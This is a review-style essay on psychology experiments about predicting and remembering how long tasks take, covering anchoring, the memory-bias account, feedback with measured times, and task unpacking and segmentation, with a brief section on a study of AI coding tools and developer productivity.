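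The psychologist Kevin Thomas and his colleagues at Plymouth used puzzles and toys to study how people estimate the duration of unfamiliar tasks. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. *Exploring the time prediction process* (Thomas, Newstead and Handley, 2003) found that people consistently overestimated how long the three-disc version would take, though less so if they had gained some experience first. They underestimated the longer five-disc version only when they had just done the three-disc one.

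*The Impact of Prior Task Experience on Bias in Predictions of Duration* (Thomas, Newstead and Handley, 2004) replaced the longer puzzle with a toy castle that students assembled from an instruction booklet. The students built the whole castle, a smaller version without its surroundings, or a single wall. They looked over the parts and the booklet before each prediction. The table gives mean times in minutes for the second task each student did, from an experiment with 80 students and a follow-up with 56.

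| Experiment | Task just finished | Next task | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | One wall | Whole castle | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| First | Smaller castle | Whole castle | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| First | Whole castle | Smaller castle | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| First | Whole castle | One wall | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Follow-up | One wall | Whole castle | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Follow-up | Three-disc puzzle | Whole castle | 6.9 | 10.2 |

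Only students who had first done a task of about half a minute underestimated how long the whole castle would take to build. Whether that task was part of the castle or an unrelated puzzle made no detectable difference. Since students could learn nothing about building castles from the puzzle, Thomas and colleagues suggest that they started their estimates from how long the short task had seemed to take.

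Anchoring doesn't explain every row. Thomas and colleagues put the smaller castle at about four minutes, which should also have pulled down predictions for the whole castle. Yet students who had just built the smaller one allowed slightly too much time for the whole castle, though the difference could be due to chance. They had already built about half of the whole castle, so perhaps they worked out how much remained and allowed for the mistakes they had made. Thomas and colleagues also mention that people tend to answer in whole minutes, which would lengthen estimates of very short tasks, but that can't explain the result for the single wall, because the average prediction was 28 seconds.

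Thomas's doctoral thesis, *Factors Influencing the Accuracy of Task Completion Time Estimates* (2004), summarized nine experiments of this kind. People tended to overestimate the duration of tasks that took up to four or five minutes and underestimate those that took 8 to 16 minutes. Practicing all or much of the same task made predictions more accurate, but doing an unrelated task first could bias them. This agrees only partly with the origami results, in which practice turned overestimates into underestimates.

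This happens even when people don't do the earlier task. Forsyth (2006), in *Determiners of accuracy when making an expected duration estimation*, asked 80 students to imagine office work and estimate how long a short and a long version of two tasks would take, in one order or the other. These students did none of the work, but Forsyth and Burt timed other students doing the same bill-paying and proofreading tasks, which gives a rough standard for comparison. The table shows the median estimates and the other students' mean times, in minutes.

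| Task | Estimated before the other version | Estimated after the other version | Time other students took |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 bills | 5 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| 20 bills | 20 | 15 | 22.2 |
| 3 pages | 10 | 14.5 | 7.0 |
| 13 pages | 35 | 30 | 24.5 |

Each estimate moved towards the version the student considered first, although the shift for the three pages could be due to chance (p = 0.11). For the five bills, the order alone turned a typical underestimate into an overestimate. The mean estimates moved further than the medians, partly because of a few extreme answers, such as six hours for reading 13 pages. Forsyth suggests that making a single estimate may update a person's general idea of how long such tasks take. He also suggests that the first task may set the scale, so that people who begin with a short task keep answering in small units.

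An anchor can also make predictions more accurate. König, Wirz and colleagues, in *The effects of previous misestimation of task duration*, had 63 students assemble a bird from 81 LEGO pieces and colour in a dinosaur, in either order. Each task took about 25 minutes. After the first task, half of the students had to say how long it had taken, which took them about ten seconds. On average, their first prediction was 42% too short and their second was 15% too short. The other students improved less, from 36% too short to 28%. The difference between the two groups' second predictions could be due to chance (p is about 0.09), so the evidence for the effect comes from how much each group improved.

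The students who were asked how long the first task had taken estimated 24 minutes, close to the actual 26.6. If they had remembered it as 10 minutes, the same question might have made their next prediction worse. An earlier task therefore helps people predict the next one when it takes about as long and they remember its length accurately, even if the work is quite different.

### Why did the origami students overestimate?

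Roy and Christenfeld suggest that the students may have used the length of the session, which they knew would be no more than an hour or so, as an upper limit on their answers. A limit that far above the true time would pull guesses upwards. But König and colleagues invited their students to 90-minute sessions, an even higher limit, and those students underestimated, predicting about 15 minutes for tasks that took about 26. A limit on the session therefore isn't enough to produce overestimation.

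The same result is a problem for the effect of novelty itself. The LEGO bird was an unfamiliar task for these students, who averaged 1.5 when asked how often they had played with LEGO since childhood, on a scale from 1 ("never") to 5 ("very often"). Yet those who built it first underestimated the time by 44%, the largest error on either task. A defender of the memory-bias account could say that the students' childhood memories of LEGO were enough to mislead them. König and colleagues also deliberately chose tasks longer than 12.5 minutes, because earlier research had found underestimation at that length. Perhaps people have only a vague idea of how long a small handicraft task takes and guess 15 or 20 minutes, which is too long for three paper rabbits and too short for a bird with 81 pieces.

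Caution may also explain the overestimation. Someone who doesn't know what a task involves has a good reason to allow extra time, which would show up as overestimation even without any misjudgment. Suppose a student thinks the rabbits are equally likely to take more or less than 11 minutes, with about two chances in three that the time falls between 4 and 33 minutes. If the possible times follow a lognormal distribution, which is common for durations and has a long tail of slow cases, their average is about 20 minutes. A student who reports that average will usually overestimate, but the errors will average out over many such tasks. Practice narrows the uncertainty and so removes the overestimation. However, caution doesn't explain why practised students went on to underestimate, or why the LEGO builders, who had similar reasons for caution, allowed too little time.

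The students who made predictions may also have worked faster because they had committed themselves to a time. Their median time was 11 minutes, compared with 13.5 for students who made no prediction, although this gap could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.36). At the slower pace, a prediction of 20 minutes would still be 48% too long, but the mean log ratio would fall from +0.10 to about +0.01, which is hardly an overestimate. Faster work could therefore explain nearly all of the reversal as measured by the log ratio, but only part of it as measured by the medians. A larger experiment could settle this by timing people who had made a private prediction without knowing that its accuracy mattered.

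### Unfamiliar projects that last years

Although the task was unfamiliar, the origami students had every step in front of them, all the materials, and a finished rabbit that showed it could be done. Someone planning a new kind of power station or research project often lacks a complete list of steps, and may not know whether one of them is possible. The experiment shows how people estimate new work when they have a complete plan, but not how they estimate when much of the work is missing from the plan.

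The students also worked without interruption, so the experiment measured task duration, not completion time. On a project lasting years, people may overestimate the hours that unfamiliar work will take and still expect to finish the project sooner than they will.

Practice also works differently on long projects. Folding nine paper rabbits, which took about twenty minutes, changed how the students judged the task. Few people build a second power station soon after the first, so builders approach each large project as beginners, although they know many of its smaller parts very well. If experience leads to underestimation, they might underestimate how long the familiar parts will take even though the whole project is new to them.

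Thomas and colleagues make a similar argument from anchoring. People who take on large construction projects have usually done smaller ones, and they will underestimate if they scale up those earlier durations too little. Unfamiliarity would then cause underestimation for large projects, even though it seemed to cause overestimation in the origami experiment. This argument extrapolates from a task with a toy castle, but one field study is consistent with it. Buehler and colleagues cite research from 1970 in which engineers consistently underestimated how long equipment overhauls in power stations would take. However, overhauls are not new to engineers, teams did the work, and the predictions reflected group judgments. To find out how unfamiliarity affects predictions for projects this large, researchers would have to compare new and routine projects of similar length.

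## Experiments on memory for past durations

People who have done a task before can learn from it only if they remember how long it took. On Kahneman and Tversky's explanation, they roughly remember but leave the memory out of their forecast. On the memory-bias account, they remember the task as shorter than it was. Prompting people to think about past durations should improve their forecasts if they neglect those durations, but if they misremember them, they need a clock or a written record, because thinking harder about a wrong memory will repeat the mistake.

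### From a short memory to a short forecast

Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie set out the memory-bias account in the 2005 review that collected 35 comparisons of predicted and actual time. They argue that people rarely time what they do, so they later have to reconstruct how long a task took, and the reconstruction tends to be too short. On this account, people use the reconstructed time as their forecast when they plan a similar task, which makes the forecast too short as well.

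According to *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism* (2014), by the psychologist Michael Roy, people reconstruct a task's duration by starting from a typical duration for that kind of task and adjusting it for the particular case. The typical duration is an average of past experience, so if people remember each task as shorter than it was, the average is too short too. People don't recall a stored figure, so their answer can depend on the question. In *Unpacking, summing and anchoring in retrospective time estimation* (2019), Roy and his colleagues found that the way they asked about a past task could change how long people remembered it taking.

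For a task that someone repeats, the log ratio of the prediction splits into three parts:

log(predicted ÷ next time) = log(remembered ÷ last time) + log(predicted ÷ remembered) + log(last time ÷ next time)

The first part is the error in memory, the second is the gap between what the person remembers and what they predict, and the third is any change in the task itself, such as practice making it quicker. Suppose a monthly report takes ten hours every time. An accountant who remembers the last one as eight hours and predicts eight has a log ratio of −0.10, which comes entirely from memory. A colleague who remembers ten hours but predicts eight because they plan for a smooth run has the same log ratio, but it comes from the second part. Researchers can distinguish the two cases only by measuring what each person remembers.

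The experiment with paired workers and observers allows a rough comparison of remembered and predicted durations. Going by the medians, workers who looked back on counting paper had a log ratio of −0.04, while those who predicted it had −0.15. If people simply predicted the durations they remembered, the two errors should have been about equal, as they were for checking spelling (+0.12 and +0.14). But the workers who looked back had just finished the task, while those who predicted had to rely on older memories of similar work, which the experiment did not measure and which may have been less accurate.

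### What might shorten a memory

Most of the proposed explanations for why people would reconstruct a past duration as too short are older than the memory-bias account. In 1969 the psychologist Ornstein argued that a period seems longer in retrospect the more of it a person has stored in memory. Block and Reed argued in 1978 that it depends instead on how many changes of context the person remembers. On either view, a morning of six errands should seem longer afterwards than a morning spent on one spreadsheet.

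Practice could make a task seem shorter in memory in the same way. A beginner at origami works out each fold separately, while a practised folder combines several folds into one movement and so has fewer steps to remember. This would explain why the origami students underestimated more after folding nine rabbits than after folding one. It also fits the finding that people tend to remember unpredictable tasks as longer than similar predictable ones.

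Other psychologists think the cause is attention, because a person absorbed in the work attends less to time and so judges that less of it has passed. Roy and colleagues note that attention best explains judgments people make while time is passing, whereas theories about the contents of memory better explain judgments made afterwards.

People could also easily remember a brief task with many parts as longer than it was, as the students who checked spelling did. Whether people usually remember tasks as too short therefore depends on which tasks they usually do. The memory-bias account can explain errors in both directions, which gives it an advantage over wishful thinking. But this also makes the account hard to refute unless someone measures how much people have stored in memory, separately from their estimates of time.

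Roy and colleagues ran an experiment in which students gave short speeches about going to college. Some spoke while another student watched, and others spoke with only the experimenter present. Afterwards, everyone estimated the length of the speech, said how many distinct ideas it had contained, and rated how engaged they had felt on a scale from 1 to 9. Students who remembered more ideas tended to overestimate the length more (r = 0.22, p = 0.05). Engagement was almost unrelated to the error (r = 0.08).

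Observers also remembered more ideas than the speakers they had watched, an average of 4.4 compared with 3.6, and overestimated the length slightly more. The difference in overestimation almost disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the number of ideas remembered, but it was already small enough to have been due to chance.

A correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in errors. It might also arise because some people give high numbers in answer to any question, whether about ideas or seconds. Speakers were supposed to be more involved in the speech than observers, but observers reported slightly more engagement (6.2 compared with 5.7), so the experiment provides little evidence about whether involvement matters. Roy and colleagues advise caution on this point.

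Their experiment with paper and spelling is better evidence that bias comes from the task and not from involvement in it. Workers and observers made the same errors on average, but the workers' predictions correlated with their actual times at 0.38, compared with −0.06 for the observers'. So the workers knew something about whether they were fast or slow, presumably from experience, but this did not reduce their average error. The most likely source of the error is a general idea of how long such a task takes, which both students in a pair could have had before they arrived.

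### The exchange with Griffin and Buehler

Dale Griffin and Roger Buehler, who had worked on the thesis study, published a comment on the memory-bias account in *Psychological Bulletin* in 2005. The memory-bias account seemed to predict many results better than their own explanation, the inside view. In *The broad applicability of memory bias and its coexistence with the planning fallacy*, Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie (2005) object that the inside view makes no prediction in many of the domains those results came from.

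This defence has a price. If an account makes no prediction about, say, a five-minute task in a laboratory, then overestimation on that task is no evidence against it, but underestimation on that task is no evidence for it either. Griffin and Buehler keep their account safe from the short-task experiments by conceding that it covers less ground. (Kahneman and Tversky's prediction about unfamiliar tasks is harder to protect in this way.)

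In their reply, Roy and colleagues concede that underestimation almost certainly has several causes and that the two accounts can coexist. They deny having claimed that only one theory is right. But they maintain that neglecting memories of past tasks can't be the whole explanation if those memories are themselves wrong. The accountant who remembers ten hours as eight would gain nothing from taking the outside view, because it would also give her an estimate of eight hours.

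The definition of the planning fallacy also allows both accounts to be true. The accountant underestimates without committing the fallacy, because she doesn't know that her earlier reports took longer than eight hours, while her colleague does commit it. The two accounts may describe different people, or the same person on different tasks.

Whether observers are less optimistic than the people doing a task may also depend on what they are asked to predict. Roy and colleagues looked at five earlier studies that compared people's predictions about their own tasks with observers' predictions. In two of them, people predicted when they would finish, often in relation to a deadline, and were more optimistic than the observers. In the other three, people predicted how long the work would take, and their bias was no different from the observers'. Observers might well be less optimistic about a finishing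 date because they aren't carried away by a plan. But if they share the same mistaken idea of how long the work takes, their predictions of its duration won't be more accurate. This division is tentative, since most of the tasks with finishing dates were also much longer.

An experiment could distinguish between the accounts by comparing the predictions of three groups who are about to repeat a task. The first group predicts without any help, the second first recalls how long the task took last time, and the third sees the measured time. If people mispredict because they misremember the duration, only the third group should predict more accurately than the first. If they remember it fairly well but neglect it, the second group should also do better, provided they use what they recall.

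That proviso matters because people can remember the past and still dismiss it. Buehler and colleagues found that people explain past delays in ways that make them seem irrelevant to the next project. Someone who blames last month's delay on a broken printer may see no reason to expect another delay, and could dismiss a measured time as easily as a remembered one.

The computer tutorial experiment in the 1994 study used a similar design for completion times. The students' average bias disappeared only when they applied what they had recalled. Nobody had corrected their memories, so remembered experience was good enough to remove that bias for finishing dates.

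### Giving people the measured time

Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008), in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, tested the remedy implied by the memory-bias account, which is to give people measured times before they predict. College students counted paper in the first experiment and wrote an essay in the second. Before the students predicted how long the task would take, the researchers told them how long they had taken on a similar one. In the third experiment, the researchers told people at places such as fast food restaurants and video arcades the average time that others had taken. The measured times made predictions more accurate in all three experiments.

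This is good evidence that measured times help people predict, but weaker evidence that distorted memory caused the original error. Giving someone a measured time before they predict corrects any error in their memory, but it also reminds them of the past when they might otherwise have thought only about the plan. The accountant would predict better with the measured time, and so might her colleague.

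The problem is clearer in the third experiment, which gave people the average time that strangers took. That average gives people an outside view, which Kahneman and Tversky would also expect to help, but it doesn't correct their memories of how long they took themselves. Roy and colleagues draw a conclusion that doesn't depend on memory: people predict well when they rely on measured durations, whether their own or other people's.

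Thomas and König (2018) report in *Knowledge of Previous Tasks* that Roy and colleagues also found that the information helped only if it was accurate. Evidently, making people think about the past was not enough. This fits the memory-bias account, but it also fits anchoring, since people could have anchored on the inaccurate number.

The experiments count against a strong version of the inside view, in which people disregard the past whatever anyone tells them, because participants used the figures they were given. But a number is unusually hard to ignore in a laboratory where someone has just supplied it.

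### Formatting the same essay twice

Thomas and König ran three experiments in which feedback about past durations appeared to make no difference. Students came to a laboratory twice, a week apart. In the first session, half of them formatted an essay on a computer and half built a toy castle. In the second, everyone predicted how long it would take to format that same essay and then did it, making up to 200 changes to match a printed copy.

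In the first experiment, all 40 students learned how long the first task had taken them. In the second, all 80 students learned this, and half had to recall that time before predicting how long the second task would take. Only the third experiment, which also had 80 students but used a shorter essay, compared students who received their time with students who didn't.

The table, from Thomas and König and the same paper's full results, gives mean times in minutes at the second session.

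| Experiment | Task a week earlier | Predicted time for the essay | Actual time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Same essay | 33.4 | 30.1 |
| First | Castle | 19.7 | 38.1 |
| Second | Same essay | 35.9 | 34.8 |
| Second | Castle | 31.2 | 39.3 |
| Third | Same essay | 23.6 | 22.7 |
| Third | Castle | 24.3 | 31.4 |

Students who had built the castle underestimated how long the essay task would take in every experiment. Students who had already formatted the essay were nearly right, with slight overestimates that could be due to chance. But neither the reminder in the second experiment (p = 0.64) nor knowing the exact duration of the first task in the third (p = 0.12) had a detectable effect on bias.

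This seems to contradict the 2008 result because the third experiment gave feedback little chance to work. Students who repeated the essay task overestimated its duration by an average of only 4%, with and without feedback combined, so there was hardly any bias to remove. The students who built the toy castle had a large bias, averaging 22%, but their feedback was about the castle and didn't improve their memory of formatting an essay. The 2008 experiments, by contrast, gave people figures for the kind of task they were about to do, and their predictions had room to improve.

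The third experiment was also fairly small. With 40 students on each side of the comparison, it had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. Among students who repeated the essay, the comparison included 20 with feedback and 20 without.

Thomas and König doubt another possible explanation, the week's delay between the feedback and the prediction, because the 2008 study found a benefit even for tasks a week apart, without a reminder. In their second experiment, the answers of students who had to recall the figure had a correlation of 0.97 with the true times. They also report that only half of these students came within ten minutes of the right answer. The two statements can hardly both be true, since the average answers were also close to the true times, so it is uncertain how well students remembered the feedback.

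Thomas and König conclude that people learn from their mistakes when they repeat a task, even if nobody tells them how long they took. The first experiment supports this. Students initially predicted 15.6 minutes for the essay and took 33.8. After learning the true figure, they predicted 33.4 minutes for the second attempt, so most of the change was in the forecast. (They then finished in 30.1, because practice had made them quicker. An accurate memory of the last attempt can still be a slightly wrong forecast of the next.)

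In the third experiment, by contrast, students who had already formatted the essay predicted almost the same time as students who had built the castle (23.6 minutes compared with 24.3). The predictions of students with formatting experience were less biased mainly because they worked faster. Thomas and König acknowledge this and treat it as a further benefit of experience, but it weakens the claim that the students had learned to predict, since the same prediction becomes more accurate if the time taken falls closer to it.

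The first sessions provide more evidence about familiarity. Students often do work like formatting an essay, but few of them build toy castles. In the first two experiments, they underestimated the time for the essay more than the time for the castle, as the memory-bias account predicts, but the essay also took longer. In the third experiment, the two tasks took about the same time, and the students still underestimated the essay more. That difference was barely significant in a one-tailed test (p = 0.047) and would not have been significant in the usual two-tailed test. The students also underestimated the time for the unfamiliar castle, so novelty didn't remove the error here as it did with the paper rabbits.

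After predicting, the students in the third experiment wrote down what they had based their answer on. The first task was cited by 85% of those who had formatted the essay and 60% of those who had built the castle. Thomas and König take these answers as evidence that people do consult the past. In the think-aloud study by Buehler and colleagues, by contrast, only 7% of students' thoughts concerned past experience. The settings partly explain the difference, since a student who returns to the same laboratory a week later has an obvious task to compare with, while one planning coursework at home has a plan to think about instead.

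### Accurate memories of life events

The memory-bias account fails at its third link if people remember durations well. Forsyth and Burt make this objection, citing a study in which Burt, Kemp and Conway (2001) asked people how long events in their own lives had lasted and asked them again ten years later. The estimates were highly accurate and hardly changed. People who remember an event's duration after ten years seem unlikely to forget how long a report took last month.

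The best reply is that people have evidence about the length of life events that they lack for tasks. A holiday or hospital stay begins and ends on particular days, and a person can often work out its length from flights, weekends, or when they went back to work. Someone who has proofread three pages has no such clues. In the Carleton University experiment, students who had just spent 58 minutes searching displays remembered it as about 42 minutes. Roy's 2014 article also cites research showing that people accurately estimate the duration of tasks on which they often receive feedback about time, but not of tasks without it.

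"Accurate" can also mean either that estimates correlate with the true durations or that they are close to them. If someone remembers every event as 20% shorter than it was, their estimates will correlate perfectly with the true durations but will all be too short. The thesis students' predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with their actual times, even though they were three weeks too early on average. Estimates that stay stable over ten years can also be biased, because people can repeat the same wrong answer.

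Burt's research on memory for durations is mixed. Thomas and König cite two of his earlier studies, one on events in people's lives and one on public events, as evidence that people remember durations as shorter than they were. Forsyth and Burt cite the same two studies to show that people reconstruct durations from general knowledge about categories of event. The 2001 result shows that memory for durations can be good, but it doesn't establish that people remember the durations of ordinary tasks without bias.

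Forsyth and Burt propose that people recall how long a kind of task usually takes and then round the figure. They present this as a rival to the memory-bias account, but Roy's 2014 description is similar, and he cites Burt and Kemp in support. Both sides now describe much the same process for estimating past and future durations. They still disagree about whether the typical duration people recall is too short, or is roughly right and errors arise when people round it and fail to allow for what is unusual about the next task.

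To help settle the matter, researchers could record how long people take over an ordinary task for several weeks, then ask them how long it usually takes, before asking for any prediction. If people's answers are already shorter than the recorded times, the error is in their memory. In the origami study, *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration* (2007), practice had similar effects on memories and predictions, but this can't settle the matter because people may have based both on the same general idea of the task.

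### A saving that developers misjudged

A trial of AI coding tools seems at first to show the same kind of false memory in professional work. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published it in 2025 as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools.

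The developers expected AI tools to cut their working time by 24%, but they took 19% longer when they could use them. Afterwards they still believed the tools had cut their working time by 20%.

The slowdown in the first trial was measured with the tools of early 2025, so it doesn't show how later tools affect completion times. METR began a second study later that year and reported on it in February 2026. Developers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). Both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR warned that the figures were unreliable because many developers had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI may well have helped most on those tasks, so the true saving was probably larger.

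The developers were still wrong about the first trial, but they may have remembered their task times correctly. To estimate how much time AI saved, they had to compare the time a task took with the time it would have taken without AI, which nobody observed. Suppose a task takes 119 minutes with AI and would have taken 100 without it. A developer who remembers the 119 minutes perfectly but imagines that the task would otherwise have taken 149 will wrongly conclude that AI saved 20%. If the developer had instead done the task both ways and remembered each time as 30% shorter than it was, the remembered times would be 83 and 70 minutes, and the developer would still correctly judge that AI had made the work slower.

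In METR's study, developers recorded their screens and then reported how long each task had taken. The 19% slowdown comes from those reports, so the developers' own figures contradicted their belief that AI had saved them time. To notice the slowdown, they would have needed to compare average times across many tasks with and without AI, which is different from remembering how long one task took.

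## Experiments that divide a task into parts

Giving people a measured time helps only if somebody has measured a similar task. Forecasters can divide a task into parts without such a measurement, because they can usually work out what the parts are.

Someone with a report to write can unpack it into steps (reading, drafting, making charts and checking references) before estimating the whole task. Or they can estimate each step separately and add up the estimates, which might be 3, 4, 2 and 1 hours, for a total of 10. If the same person would have allowed only 7 hours for "the report", the extra 3 hours are the segmentation effect.

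Both procedures usually lengthen estimates, which researchers can show by comparing two groups of predictions. To show that the procedures make estimates more accurate, researchers must also time people doing the task, and many of these experiments omit that step.

### Support theory

The idea behind unpacking comes from research on probability. In 1994 Tversky and Koehler proposed support theory, on which people judge the probability of an event from how much evidence, or "support", its description brings to mind. If s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for the alternative, then

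judged probability of A = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)).

Two descriptions of the same event can have different support. Suppose "death from disease" has a support of 6 and "death from any other cause" has a support of 4. The judged probability of disease is then 0.60. If someone instead reads "death from cancer, heart attack or any other disease", they may think of cases they had overlooked, raising the support to 8 and the judged probability to 0.67.

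A later version of the theory, by Rottenstreich and Tversky in 1997, also covers people who judge each part separately. For an event with two parts, it implies

s(whole) ≤ s(part 1 or part 2) ≤ s(part 1) + s(part 2).

If time estimates work the same way, people will give the shortest estimate for a task described as a whole, an equal or longer one after reading a list of its parts, and the longest when they estimate each part and add up the results. The theory does not imply that the longest estimate is the most accurate.

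### Gifts, a date, a document and a meal

Kruger and Evans applied this idea to time in 2004. *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration* (Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, 2014) summarizes their proposal that people don't naturally break a complex task down in enough detail, so prompting them to do so makes them consider parts they would have left out. Kruger and Evans asked people how many days they would take to finish their Christmas shopping. People who first listed everyone they planned to buy a gift for gave longer estimates than those who answered directly.

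The other tasks were preparing for a date, formatting a document and making a meal. People imagined that the date was with someone they had recently met, and the document was plain text to be formatted on a word processor. A page can need dozens of small changes, which makes formatting tedious in a way that is easy to overlook.

Kruger and Evans also found that unpacking has less effect on a task with few parts, as one would expect if people forget parts. Suppose each gift takes half an hour to buy. If a shopper has twelve recipients but thinks of only eight, they allow four hours for six hours of shopping, and writing out the list adds two hours to the estimate. A shopper with only three recipients probably remembers them all anyway, so the list adds nothing. If listing merely made people more cautious, it should have lengthened estimates for simple tasks too.

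For tasks that people carried out, unpacking made estimates more accurate by lengthening ones that had been too short. Roy et al. also conclude in their review of the experiments that unpacking helped when people tended to underestimate. According to NYU Stern's *Prof. Justin Kruger's research on punctuality is cited*, a summary of press coverage, people made "much more accurate guesses" on all four tasks after unpacking them. But one of the tasks was preparing for an imagined date, which has no actual preparation time, so that experiment can only show that the estimates got longer.

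### Adding up separate estimates

In 2008 Forsyth and Burt published three experiments on segmentation, comparing the time people allocated to a task as a whole with the total time people allocated to its subtasks. The total for the subtasks was significantly larger in all three experiments.

Rounding to multiples of five could have caused the effect, so in the third experiment people marked their estimates on a time line, which doesn't encourage such rounding. The sum of the parts was still larger than the estimate for the whole, so Forsyth and Burt concluded that rounding probably doesn't account for the effect.

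The time line doesn't rule out another explanation, which doesn't involve forgotten steps. If people overestimate short tasks and underestimate long ones, dividing a long task turns it into several short ones, each of which they will overestimate. The line that Roy and colleagues fitted to predictions of paper counting and spell checking illustrates this, though it is too uncertain to use for real forecasts. For a two-minute task, it gives a log ratio of +0.27, or an estimate of 3.7 minutes, so three such tasks add up to 11.2 minutes. For a single six-minute task, it gives −0.05, or 5.3 minutes, which is less than half that sum.

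According to Roy et al., Forsyth and Burt found that adding up estimates for the parts reduced the error when people were likely to underestimate the task, but produced an overestimate when a single estimate was likely to be about right.

Forsyth and Burt's earlier experiments on grouping office tasks show how large the shift can be. For one set of long tasks, students who gave a single estimate had a log ratio of −0.16, based on the average times, while students who planned the tasks separately had one of 0.00. For one set of short tasks, the log ratio was +0.05 with a single estimate and +0.20 with separate ones. So planning the tasks separately moved the estimates by almost the same amount in both sets, relative to the actual times. It corrected the students who had allowed too little time and misled those who had been nearly right. (In the other two sets, separate planning moved the log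 ratio in the same direction but by less.)

A shift of 0.16 means multiplying an estimate by about 1.44. This suggests that if a forecaster's single estimate is x times the true time, dividing the task will change it to about 1.44x. Measured by the log ratio, the new estimate is closer to the truth only if x is below 1 ÷ √1.44, or about 0.83.

| Single estimate for a 60-minute task | Estimate after dividing it | Effect on accuracy |
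|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 58 minutes | almost removes the error |
| 50 minutes | 72 minutes | replaces an underestimate with an equally large overestimate |
| 55 minutes | 79 minutes | makes the error larger |
| 65 minutes | 94 minutes | makes an overestimate worse |

Someone who is only slightly optimistic would therefore estimate more accurately without dividing the task. The factor of 1.44 comes from two sets of office tasks and will differ elsewhere, but any factor above 1 makes estimates less accurate for people whose optimism is slight enough.

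### A theft and three science videos

Two studies of memory allow a closer look at this rule, because researchers can know exactly how long a past event and each of its parts lasted.

Witnesses in criminal cases often have to say how long a crime lasted, and there is usually no recording to check their estimates against. Gasper, Roy and Flowe (2019), in *Improving Time Estimation in Witness Memory*, showed people a 23-second video of a man stealing something from a parked car. Half of the viewers estimated the length of the whole theft first, and the other half estimated the lengths of its parts first. Roy et al. used the same design with 54 college students, who watched three short science videos on grapefruit juice, fingerprints and ancient wheat. The table converts the average log ratios into typical estimates.

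| Event | True length | Estimate of the whole, given first | Estimate of the whole, given after the parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft (154 online workers) | 23 seconds | 14 seconds (log ratio −0.21) | 20 seconds (−0.06) |
| Three videos (54 students) | 8.8 minutes | 8.5 minutes (−0.02) | 10.2 minutes (+0.06) |

In both studies, people gave longer estimates for the whole when they estimated the parts first. This removed most of the error for the theft but turned a nearly correct estimate of the videos into an overestimate. People underestimated the shorter event, contrary to the usual pattern, so a forecaster can't use a task's length alone to decide whether to divide it, and the direction of the original error matters more.

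The result for the theft isn't fully reliable. In an earlier experiment with the same video, 66 students estimated the whole theft at about 10 seconds, and estimating the parts first made no detectable difference. Adding up their separate estimates did help: the sum came to 14 seconds, which is still far too short but closer to 23. (The questionnaire had left out the two seconds in which the thief walks away, so the true total for the parts was 21.)

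The online workers' median estimates, in seconds, don't support the conclusion that people judge small parts of a task more accurately than the whole.

| Part of the theft | Estimate | True length |
|---|---|---|
| Walking up to the car | 5 | 3 |
| Inspecting the car | 5 | 8 |
| Unlocking the door | 3 | 6 |
| Removing the items | 3 | 4 |
| Walking away | 3 | 2 |

The estimates hardly reflect which parts were long. They range from 3 to 5 seconds, while the true lengths range from 2 to 8. People overestimated the two shortest parts and underestimated the others, so the errors partly cancelled out. Gasper and colleagues attribute the better sum in their first experiment to this kind of cancellation. A project manager who needs to know which stage will overrun would get little help from separate estimates this inaccurate, even if their total were right.

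### Do people forget the steps?

The students had just watched all three science videos, and the researchers asked them about each one, so they can't have overlooked a whole part of the task, as a shopper might overlook an aunt. Forgetting could still have affected how much weight they gave each video.

Roy et al. attribute the longer estimates to anchoring instead. People tend to overestimate a short event, and if they estimate it first, they carry the same bias over to later answers to keep the durations in proportion. Someone who remembers the two-minute grapefruit video as three minutes has to give a longer estimate for the four-minute wheat video, and a still longer one for the whole series. Students who saw and estimated the shortest video first gave longer estimates for it and for the middle video. Their estimates for the whole series were also longer, but that difference could be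 due to chance (p = 0.11).

Students who estimated the whole series first also gave shorter estimates for two of the three videos than students who estimated the individual videos first. A reminder of forgotten steps can't explain this, because the researchers named the same three videos in both cases and changed only the order of the questions.

In a further experiment, 59 students watched the three videos, and the researchers told half of them the true length of the first one. The others estimated it themselves, usually too high. They then overestimated the series by about 22%, while those who knew the true length underestimated it by about 6%. But the students who knew the true length also underestimated the longest video, which the others judged about right.

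In this experiment, the separate estimates also added up to about the same total as the single estimate for the series, whether or not students knew the length of the first video. The segmentation effect therefore doesn't always occur. Even in the previous experiment, the sum was only about 5% longer than the single estimate.

In the online study with a song, a news report and a questionnaire, the 381 participants' median estimates for the parts add up to 11.0 minutes, almost the same as the median estimate of 10.9 minutes for the whole session. The parts actually took about 9.8 minutes in total, while the session took 12.1 because it also included instructions between the parts. Going by the average log ratios, participants overestimated the parts by about 19% in total but underestimated the session by about 15%. Most of this seemingly larger mismatch arises because the session lasted longer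 than the parts combined.

Roy et al. mention the instruction time but think it makes the mismatch more remarkable. It could equally mean that people overlooked the time between the parts when they judged the session. If so, they did forget something, but a list of the parts wouldn't have reminded them of it.

*Unpacking a time interval lengthens its perceived temporal distance* (Liu, Li and Sun, 2014) found that people judged a fixed interval of time to be longer when its description divided it into parts. Forgotten steps can't explain this result either, because an interval of time contains no steps to forget. The result fits the broader observation that people often judge a quantity to be smaller than the sum of its parts.

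Dividing a task can therefore lengthen an estimate even when people haven't forgotten any steps, though forgetting may still contribute. Anchoring on the first estimate can't explain the Christmas shopping result, because those shoppers listed names and didn't estimate the time for each gift. Forgetting could also explain why unpacking has less effect on tasks with few parts. Roy et al. offer one explanation for both unpacking and segmentation, but the two may well lengthen estimates for partly different reasons.

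Dividing a task into parts can correct an estimate by reminding forecasters of work they had left out. But an estimate that grows because small quantities seem larger than they are, or because the first answer was too high, can exceed the true duration.
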